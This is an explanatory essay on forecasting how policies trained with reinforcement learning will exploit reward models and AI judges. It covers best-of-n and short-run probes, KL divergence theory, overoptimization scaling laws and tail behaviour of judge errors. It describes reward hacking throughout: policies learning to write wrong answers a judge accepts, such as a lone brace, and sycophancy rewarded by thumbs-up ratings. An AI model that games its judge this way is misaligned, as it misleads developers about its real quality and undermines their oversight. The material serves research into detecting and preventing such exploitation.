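# Short optimization runs as forecasts of how a reward model or AI judge will be exploited

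## What a probe run is and what it is meant to forecast

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Lambert's introduction to the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this cycle as often running over thousands or millions of batches. For some tasks the score can come from a mechanical check, such as a comparison with an answer key. Most of what people want from a language model has no such check, and paying people to grade every answer would cost far too much, so developers have a second model do the grading.

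That second model is the judge. It may be a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, a general-purpose language model prompted to assess whether the answer is good, or a verifier that compares the answer with a reference solution. All of them make mistakes, and a policy trained against a judge for long enough can end up writing mostly answers that the judge scores incorrectly.

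In a probe run, a developer optimizes a little against a reward model or AI judge before starting a long run, in the hope of forecasting how the long run will exploit it. The developer picks the best of several samples, trains briefly, or trains a small model, and then looks at what goes wrong.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The proxy reward is the judge's score, which training pushes up. The gold reward is a better measure of quality that stands in for the truth, though it can be imperfect. In that paper it was itself a reward model, a larger one whose labels trained the smaller judges. Elsewhere it is a rule-based checker or human labels. Overoptimization is the regime in which raising the proxy reward further leaves the gold reward unchanged or lowers it.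 Typically, the gold reward rises with the proxy reward at first, then levels off and falls.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of his course that an overoptimized policy really has improved at raising the judge's score, on new prompts as well as old. Scoring held-out prompts with the same judge therefore won't detect overoptimization.

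An ordinary test of the judge is not enough to show how it will be exploited, because it measures the error rate on one fixed collection of answers. The policy generates its own answers, and every update shifts them towards whatever the judge scored well. Suppose one answer in five hundred has a flaw that the judge rewards. That answer scores higher than the others in its batch, so the update makes it slightly more likely and the next batch contains more like it. As this repeats, a flaw that added only a fraction of a percentage point to the judge's error rate on the test can end up in most of what the policy writes.

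Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with frozen judges. In one pairing, a half-billion-parameter policy trained on grade-school mathematics against a 3-billion-parameter judge that had no access to the reference answers. At the start, the judge accepted about 27 percent of the policy's wrong answers. Between steps 101 and 150 it accepted 86 percent, while the policy's accuracy on held-out problems had dropped from 0.33 to 0.25. Because the judge was frozen, the increase came from a change in the kind of wrong answers it graded. A larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted one answer that worked through a word problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

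A more accurate judge can be exploited more often. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two verifiers, one a fine-tuned descendant of the other. The descendant was more accurate on a static test (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for its parent. On hard problems, the policy came to exploit the descendant in all three runs and the parent in one of three.

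In that experiment, however, Lyu and colleagues had planted strings like the brace in the policy by fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning began, because at this scale the policy hardly ever produced them unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 natural answers showed any of the 14 flaws under study. Three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A flaw can therefore go unexploited if it is rare enough and the run is short enough, because the policy cannot be rewarded for a flaw it never samples.

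### Light and heavy optimization

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. At n = 1 the judge has no influence, and its influence grows with n. Because the policy doesn't change, the developer can work out the results for many values of n from one large batch of answers.

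Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict each answer's score, and credits the answer by how far its actual score lies above or below that prediction. It also clips each update so that no single step moves the policy far. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in the experiments of Wang and of Lyu and colleagues, and credits each by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. If seven answers to a hard problem fail and the eighth is nonsense that the judge accepts, only the nonsense gets positive credit. Either algorithm can include a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting policy.

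Researchers usually measure that drift by KL divergence, in nats. Roughly, it is how much more probable the optimized policy's answers are under that policy than under the starting policy, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over many answers. Zero means that the policy has not changed. For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated from n alone. It grows only with the logarithm of n, so OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the method as suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

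Gao and colleagues found that a best-of-n probe can't be matched to the point in a training run with the same KL divergence, because reinforcement learning reaches the same improvement, and the same damage, at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

### Three ways to examine a judge

The quickest option is to score the judge on a fixed set of responses with known labels. This shows what the judge accepts, and in particular its false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses (or of responses with one particular fault) that it passes. Anyone can repeat the test exactly and use it to compare dozens of judges in an afternoon. But the test doesn't involve the policy, so it cannot show which of the judge's errors the policy will encounter. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*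 (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy produced different policies.

Brief optimization tests the judge on the policy's own answers. Best-of-n shows which of these answers the judge ranks highest, but it is limited to answers that the starting policy already writes. At the natural rate that Lyu and colleagues measured, about one flawed answer in 9,200, a best-of-16 probe would include such an answer on roughly one prompt in 575. A short training run can go further because the policy changes during the run and a flaw can compound, but it misses anything that happens only later in training.

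Both kinds of probe need a source of gold reward to show that quality has suffered, and both are noisy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* that best-of-n assessments of a reward model differed substantially depending on whether they kept the answer it ranked first or the one it ranked second.

Running the full training is the most direct way to test a reward model, but it is less conclusive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues list three problems with judging a reward model by the policy it produces. First, the training, including the tuning of its settings, has to be finished before the policy can be judged. Second, a single run may not be representative, and its outcome may not carry over to another policy. Third, training usually includes safeguards such as the KL penalty, so a good result may be due to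 the safeguard rather than the reward model.

A full run also shows only what somebody measures. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that praised and validated nearly anything users told it, then withdrew the update three days later. In Lambert's account, a reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards in training. The offline benchmarks looked good, and users in side-by-side trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

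The three tests can give conflicting results. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, describes some that score well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lag behind in PPO, so a best-of-n probe would not have revealed the problem. Either the base model or the training prompts of these reward models did not match the policy's.

### Two readings of a probe

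A hypothetical AI judge for a help-desk assistant rates long answers somewhat higher than customers do. A developer samples several answers to each of a few hundred questions, keeps the one the judge scores highest for each question (best-of-n), and has people grade those answers. The developer puts the judge's scores and the human grades on the same scale, set so that they agree at the start.

| n | Judge's score | People's score | Gap | Average length in words |
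|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 150 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 210 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 290 |

One measurement is the gap between proxy reward (the judge's score) and gold reward (people's scores). From n = 1 to n = 4, selecting by the judge's preferences helps somewhat, although people's scores rise only half as much as the judge's. From n = 4 to n = 16, the judge's score rises another 0.9 points and people's scores don't improve. Gao and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the judge. Any imperfect judge will produce some gap, because picking the highest of several noisy scores selects for lucky noise along with quality. The flattening of people's scores therefore matters more than the existence of a gap (and a drop of 0.1 could itself be noise).

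The other measurement is feature drift, the change in response traits such as length, which nearly doubles here. Measuring drift is much cheaper because it needs no gold labels. It also helps identify the fault, whereas the gap only shows that there is one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which the reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A developer might well have noticed this by counting apologies in the winning responses of a best-of-n probe, but might have missed it by counting only words.

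Drift alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, either. People often prefer longer answers, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that reward models pick up this preference. In the example, length and quality rise together up to n = 4, and only the people's scores show where length stopped helping.

### Five things a forecast can claim

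"Predicting reward hacking" can mean at least five different things, and success at one of them does not imply success at another.

The simplest forecast is whether exploitation will occur at all. To be meaningful, it must specify a run length and a threshold for what counts as exploitation. Lyu and colleagues count a flaw as exploited once the share of evaluation answers that show the flaw, are wrong and still pass the judge has risen by at least five percentage points at two successive checks. They only check up to step 300, so a forecast of "no exploitation" can be correct by their measure even if exploitation begins later.

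A developer who wants to patch the judge needs to know which flaw the policy will exploit first. Lyu and colleagues forecast this from exposure, which combines how often the starting policy produces a flaw with how often the judge accepts it. Even a correct forecast of the first flaw may not hold for the end of the run. In three of four runs in one of their experiments, another flaw had replaced the first by step 300.

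A probe run can also be used to forecast onset, the step at which exploitation first passes the stated threshold. Onset depends heavily on which threshold is chosen. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of models learning to write code, sets it at half of all sampled answers, ten times the rise that Lyu and colleagues require. Wang used two thresholds, at 30 and 50 percent of the judge's remaining room for error. With the half-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, exploitation typically crossed the lower threshold near step 49, and in three of four runs it never crossed the higher one before training ended. Deng and colleagues also found that repeated runs with identical settings reach onset at different steps, so they forecast a range of onsets with probabilities attached.

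In Wang's results, the level at which exploitation settled, its plateau, did not track how soon exploitation started. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, exploitation crossed the lower threshold at about step 19 for the smaller policy and step 34 for the larger, yet the plateaus were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.80 of the room for error. Two other pairings of policy and judge both crossed at about step 17 but settled at 0.97 and 0.82. Each figure comes from only two to four runs, so the second decimal is unreliable, but an early-warning signal for onset would have been a poor guide to depth here.

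Finally, a forecast may be meant only to rank judges by how safe they are to train against, or training recipes (the order of the prompts, the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt) by how long they delay exploitation. Deng and colleagues say they care more about ranking than about reproducing the exact course of any run. A ranking can be correct even if the forecast is wrong in the same way for every candidate. Suppose a probe predicts that exploitation will begin at step 100 under one recipe and step 200 under another, but it actually begins at steps 40 and 80. The ranking is still correct, and a developer who uses it will choose the better recipe, the second. But if the developer also relies on the forecast to decide when to stop, and picks step 150 to leave a safety margin, the policy will already have been exploiting the judge for 70 steps.

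## Theory: how much optimization best-of-n sampling applies

Best-of-n sampling applies a small, predictable amount of optimization. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy by just under six nats of KL divergence, so the probe can reveal only some of a judge's faults.

### Deriving the divergence

For a given prompt, each response has a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's output that the judge scores below it. If each individual response has negligible probability, the position of a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest position. The probability that all n positions fall below u is u^n, so the winner's position has density n·u^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 everywhere for the starting policy.

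The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between those two densities, averaged over winners. That gives log n plus (n − 1) times the winners' average value of log u, which works out at −1/n. So, with natural logarithms:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula doesn't depend on the judge or the policy. The winner's average position on the line is n/(n + 1).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the starting policy's responses that the winner outscores, on average |
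|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

When n is large, the second term is close to 1 and the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so each additional nat requires about e, or 2.7, times as many samples. Ten nats would take about 60,000 responses per prompt, and twenty nats about 1.3 billion.

The formula is only an upper bound, though researchers long used it as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their simplest counterexample, a policy has two equally likely responses, and the judge prefers one. Best-of-n returns the worse one only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true divergence never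 exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can do no more than return the better response every time.

The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If δ is one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16, but about 2 nats at n = 1,000, which is too loose to be useful. Long free-form answers usually meet the condition at modest n, but short factual answers don't. With Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, and hand-picked prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around n = 20.

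Tied scores have the same effect, which matters for verifiers that only pass or fail an answer. Once the sample contains a passing answer, best-of-n returns an arbitrary passing one, and further draws change nothing. The ceiling is log(1/w), where w is the share of the policy's answers that pass. Beirami and colleagues derive this value for the related method of sampling until a response clears a threshold. If a verifier passes a quarter of the policy's answers, a best-of-n probe can apply at most 1.39 nats, and it applies most of that by n = 8.

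### Patterns the starting policy rarely produces

Best-of-n sampling picks from n responses drawn from the starting policy, so it can make any response at most n times as likely, and a response with probability zero stays at zero.

If a pattern appears in a share p of the policy's responses, the chance that n draws contain it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the judge gives its highest scores to a flaw found in one response in 500. For a given prompt, 16 draws include the flaw 3 percent of the time, 64 draws 12 percent, and 1,000 draws 86 percent. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p draws, which is about 1,500 in this example.

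A probe covers many prompts, which helps somewhat. With 300 prompts and 16 draws each, the developer has 4,800 responses, of which about ten will have the flaw, and nearly all of those will win. Somebody who reads the 300 winners may well notice the nine or ten flawed ones, but somebody who only looks at average gold reward probably won't, because 97 percent of the winners are unaffected. For flaws as rare as those in Lyu and colleagues' paper, the same probe would have only a 41 percent chance of containing even one flawed response.

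In training, by contrast, a rare flaw can become more common with each round. A simple case is a policy that repeatedly learns to imitate its own best-of-2 winners. The best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy is distributed like the best of four from the original, so each round doubles the effective n. If the imitation were perfect, ten rounds would match best-of-1,024 and twenty rounds would match best-of-n with n above a million, even though the developer draws only two responses at a time. After ten rounds, the one-in-500 flaw would appear in 87 percent of responses.

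*BOND* (2024), which introduces a method for training a policy to imitate best-of-n, tested something close to this. When the policy was trained towards a fixed target of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the reward rose and then levelled off, soonest for the smallest n. When the researchers instead updated the target every 1,000 steps to follow the policy, the reward kept rising with n = 2 and n = 4.

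Ordinary policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, compound differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each response. If the judge scores one response far above the rest, the time that response needs to take over is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is its initial probability. A rare response grows slowly because the policy seldom samples it and because a given change in its adjustable number moves a small probability less than a large one. While the response is rare, its probability therefore grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its current value.

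In the simplified policy, a flaw takes about as long to go from one response in 500 to one in 250 as it then takes to reach one in ten. A short run that stopped halfway would therefore end with the flaw in only one response in 250. Real language models share their weights across all responses and prompts, so a flaw that raises the score on one prompt can spread to others, and growth may be faster than calculated here. The slow start is still a reason to count known flaws in a short run directly instead of waiting for average quality to drop.

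### Why the best judge for selection can be a poor one for training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the judge's scores. If a developer squeezed all the scores closer together without changing their order, best-of-n would still pick the same responses. Policy gradient methods also use the sizes of the scores.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge, meaning one that ranks every pair of responses as the gold reward does, is always optimal for best-of-n. The response with the highest proxy reward in any sample also has the highest gold reward, so no other judge could pick a better one.

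For policy gradient, accuracy guarantees very little. Speed depends on reward variance, which is how widely the judge's scores are spread over the responses that this particular policy is likely to write. When the variance is low, every likely response scores about the same and the gradient almost vanishes. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too, so the gradient cannot recover quickly as training moves the policy. They prove that the time needed for any given rise in reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes that minimum time ten times longer.

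A small example shows how the two methods differ. A policy produces poor, fair and good responses equally often. Judge A ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores, because most of its scale covers responses this policy almost never produces. Judge B reverses the order of poor and fair.

| Response | Gold reward | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
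| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Under best-of-4, the average gold reward is 0.90 with judge A and 0.81 with judge B, since B sometimes picks a poor response over a fair one when the sample contains no good one. Under policy gradient, with the simplified policy described above, gold reward starts rising 35 times as fast with judge B as with judge A. A best-of-n probe and a short training run would therefore rank the judges in opposite orders, and each ranking would be correct for the optimization method used.

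Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and a high-quality reward model served as the gold reward. They trained five judges on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, while the other five were right on 59 to 66 percent of pairs drawn from the policy's own responses. But the sixth judge's reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training on it raised gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate judges. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect judges worked better than training on the gold reward.

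After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy (measured on the policy's responses and on others) was 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy does not establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

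Multiplying all the scores by a constant to raise their variance did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues point out that when scores barely differ, a gradient estimated from samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the signal.

High variance does not mean a judge is good, either. The same study compared four publicly available reward models on several starting policies. The model with the lowest score on RewardBench produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in proxy reward, but gold reward did not show a matching rise. The judge that raised gold reward the most also differed between starting policies. A developer who probes judges with one policy and then trains another may therefore rank the judges wrongly, even if the judges and the method stay the same.

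The ranking of judges can also change with the length of the run. In the Pythia experiment, gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on an imperfect judge than when it was trained on the gold reward, and in longer runs with an imperfect judge it could fall. A short training run favours judges the policy learns from quickly, and it can make a judge the policy learns from slowly look safe only because the policy has barely changed.

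### Errors among the judge's highest scores

As n grows, best-of-n selects from a narrower range of top-scoring responses. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1 percent of the judge's scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that gold reward under best-of-n is an average of the gold reward at each quantile u of the judge's scores, weighted by the density n·u^(n−1). Gold reward can therefore fall as n grows only if responses near the very top have lower gold reward, on average, than responses ranked slightly below them.

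*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways gold reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Sampling with a small n mainly tests whether the judge can tell ordinary responses apart. At large n, the result depends on the judge's largest errors and how often it makes them.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the judge's score as true quality plus an error. In their model, what a very high score implies about quality depends on whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

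The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is light-tailed. An error of more than six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than three. A huge error is therefore unlikely to explain an extreme score, and the response is probably very good as well as somewhat lucky. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails. An error above six is only about six times rarer than one above three, so an extreme score most likely comes from an enormous error on a response of ordinary quality.

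Kwa and colleagues prove both cases, assuming that the error is independent of quality and that some technical conditions hold. If the error is light-tailed, selecting for higher and higher scores raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, quality eventually falls back to the starting policy's average.

Heavy-tailed errors also make KL divergence unreliable as a safety measure. A policy that almost always behaves normally, but very occasionally writes a response whose score is enormously inflated by error, can have an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero. A penalty on divergence does not prevent this, and a small divergence does not guarantee that little exploitation has taken place.

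A probe can easily miss the difference between the two kinds of tail, even though one judge might improve the policy indefinitely and the other might ruin it. Suppose two judges have identical gold reward at every position except within the top share δ of responses. Gui and colleagues prove that the judges' best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range of gold reward, the same expression as the chance of sampling a rare pattern. If the judges differ only in the top one in 10,000 responses, a best-of-16 probe can separate them by at most 0.16 percent of the range, far too little to detect with a few hundred human grades.

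Simulations by Gui and colleagues show that a heavy tail can go undetected even after hundreds of responses are drawn. They drew errors from Student's t distributions, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, gold reward peaked and had declined by n = 512. With 30, it was still at its highest at n = 512, although theory predicts that it eventually returns to the starting average in both cases. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses actually drawn.

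Even with light-tailed errors, best-of-n can eventually make answers worse if the judge's errors depend on quality. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) consider a judge whose scores are Gaussian for both correct and wrong answers, with a higher average for correct ones. If the wrong answers' scores vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse, because with enough draws the highest-scoring wrong answer outscores the highest-scoring correct one. The crossover is at roughly n = exp(d²/2s²), where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations.

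The crossover is very sensitive to s. With d = 1, it comes at about n = 7 if s is 0.5 and at about n = 3,000 if s is 0.25. Yano and colleagues propose estimating these quantities from unlabelled scores by fitting two overlapping Gaussians, and using the result to decide when to stop sampling. This could be useful, but it infers the tail from the body of the distribution, which works only if the scores remain Gaussian throughout the tail.

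Evidence about the tails of real judges' score distributions is limited. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, using public collections with 32 responses to each prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation, but 32 responses per prompt give little information beyond the top 3 percent. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, one reward model was given the answers without the questions. Its best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen six percentage points by n = 256. When the same model was also given the questions, its accuracy showed no statistically reliable decline.

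Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails directly. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately Gaussian. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were more ambiguous, with one outlier that could have indicated a heavy tail. Because sampling reaches the extreme tail so slowly, they also ran an automated search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored only about two points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 percent of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence. This is consistent with a light tail, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavy one.

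According to this result, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had found it with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. The features that earn a response an undeserved score may also make it worse. If they are right, a developer who showed that a judge's scores were light-tailed would still need gold labels on heavily optimized responses to know whether training against the judge was safe.

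## Experiments with a known gold reward: extending the curve from a short probe

Human gold labels on heavily optimized responses are expensive. Differences in average quality are small, so each point on a curve of gold reward needs many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a model as the gold reward, so they could follow the curve well beyond the range of an ordinary probe and check how much of the later part could have been predicted from the early part.

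### A large reward model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train judges of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each judge, either by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the judge's score and the gold model's score during optimization.

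They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

Gold reward rises and then falls on average, but single prompts don't follow this pattern. From 10 responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and from 30,000 an answer about a pothole (0.55). A developer who reads only a few winners at each n may see improvement, decline or no pattern.

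### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that two simple formulas fitted the average gold reward:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ for each method and judge. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode.

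Setting the slope to zero gives both peaks. The best-of-n curve, αd − βd², has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, or four times that KL divergence, the gold reward is back to its starting value.

The reinforcement learning curve is αd − βd log d, with slope α − β − β log d. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

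Small errors in β shift the predicted peak much more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because the reinforcement learning formula for the peak has α/β in an exponent. If α/β is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. Estimating β 10 percent too high moves the predicted peak to 32 nats, and estimating it 10 percent too low moves it to 106. For a best-of-n curve that peaks at 6.25 nats, the same errors move the predicted peak to 5.2 and 7.7 nats.

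The reinforcement learning formula is also least reliable at the start of a run, the only part a short run covers. It implies an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes that problem, but Gao and colleagues found that the modified formula extrapolated substantially worse.

Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the two coefficients gives another reason why β is hard to estimate from early readings. Independent Gaussian noise in the judge's scores slows the rise of gold reward but never reverses it, and they attribute part of α to this kind of loss. They think β mostly reflects responses unlike any in the judge's training data, where the patterns the judge learned no longer hold. A light probe stays close to the policy's usual output, so it produces few of the responses that determine β.

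The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the judge. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit every judge, and β fell as the judges grew. A developer with several small judges could therefore extend the trend to forecast a larger judge's curve. Gao and colleagues used these trends to predict peak gold reward at different sizes. The trends with the amount of training data were less regular.

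### How far the extrapolation has been tested

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that a curve fitted only to the earlier range predicted the new results accurately. Because they chose the formula first, this was a real forecast, and it is the best evidence that a best-of-n curve can be extended beyond the probe used to fit it.

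The extension was shorter than the sample counts suggest, though. Using sixty times as many responses raised d by only about 30 percent, from 2.4 to 3.2, whereas going from n = 16 to n = 1,400 would raise it by 85 percent. The fit also used data up to 6 nats, which for many judges would include most of the climb.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and compared it with the later part, but they had chosen the formula after looking at complete runs.

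They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, and their fits consistently underestimated it at larger KL divergences. This matters less than a failure to predict gold reward would, because a developer can read the proxy reward directly during a long run. But it also means a developer can't use the formulas to forecast the proxy reward at which gold reward will peak, and the proxy reward is often the only number available at every step of a long run.

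Gao and colleagues also advise caution about extrapolating their scaling laws to more capable policies. They expect that the laws may break down once a policy can manipulate a judge strategically, which their models were too weak to do.

### Why a short probe locates the peak badly

A calculation with invented coefficients shows how far off a forecast can be even if the best-of-n formula is exactly right. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. A developer who probes only up to n = 16 reaches d = 1.35. The table shows the results if the true β is 0.05 lower or higher.

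| β | Gold reward at n = 16 | KL divergence at the peak | n at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.08 | 11.1 nats | about 180,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 4.0 nats | about 150 | 1.00 |

Neighbouring rows differ by only 0.09 at n = 16. If the developer grades 300 winning responses and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.06. An error of 0.09 would not be unusual, but it would move the predicted peak from 1,400 responses to 150 or 180,000, depending on its direction.

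This case is still favourable because it assumes that the developer knows α. If α is unknown, the developer needs readings at two or more values of n, and errors in them can compound. Suppose that the true coefficients are 1 and 0.2, and that the reading at n = 16 is exact but the reading at n = 4 is off by 0.05. The fitted curve then peaks at about n = 80 if the n = 4 reading is too high, and at about n = 40 billion if it is too low.

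The curve is flat near its peak, so a moderate error in the forecast reduces the gold reward only slightly. With the true β at 0.2, a developer who stopped at n = 150 would get a gold reward of 1.20, and one who went on to n = 180,000 would get 1.11, against a best possible 1.25. Larger errors do much more harm when the developer stops too late than when they stop too early. Stopping at n = 80 still gives 1.16, but at the divergence that corresponds to n = 40 billion, the gold reward drops to 0.15. Drawing that many responses is impractical, but a long reinforcement learning run has no such practical limit on its divergence.

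A short best-of-n probe is therefore better at estimating the early slope than at finding the peak. To find the peak, a developer has to sample up to it or close to it. If that isn't feasible, stopping early is sensible, because undershooting the peak does much less harm than overshooting it.

### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

Even a well-measured best-of-n peak doesn't directly show when to stop training, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or damage. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a policy also increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward.

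Plotting gold reward against proxy reward brings the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n closer together, but they still differ. Early in training, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, though it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did. A developer who uses the best-of-n plot to forecast a reinforcement learning run would therefore overestimate gold reward early in training and underestimate its peak.

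Gao and colleagues also report results that make transfer look easier. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same judge. The larger policy gained less because it started from a better position, but the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both. If this holds generally, a probe with a small policy could help locate the peak for a large one, but the comparison covered only two sizes.

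Adding a KL penalty didn't change the relation between divergence and gold reward. It made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Developers often collect fresh labels and train a new reward model partway through a run, which would change the forecast. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to a run of k equal stages, each with a new judge, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up. Gold reward is then higher by βd log k, and the peak moves k times further out in d, or k² times in KL divergence. With three judges in turn, the peak would lie at nine times the divergence. They did not test this, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many stages, but it shows why a forecast from a probe of one frozen judge may be too pessimistic about a run that keeps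 replacing its judges.

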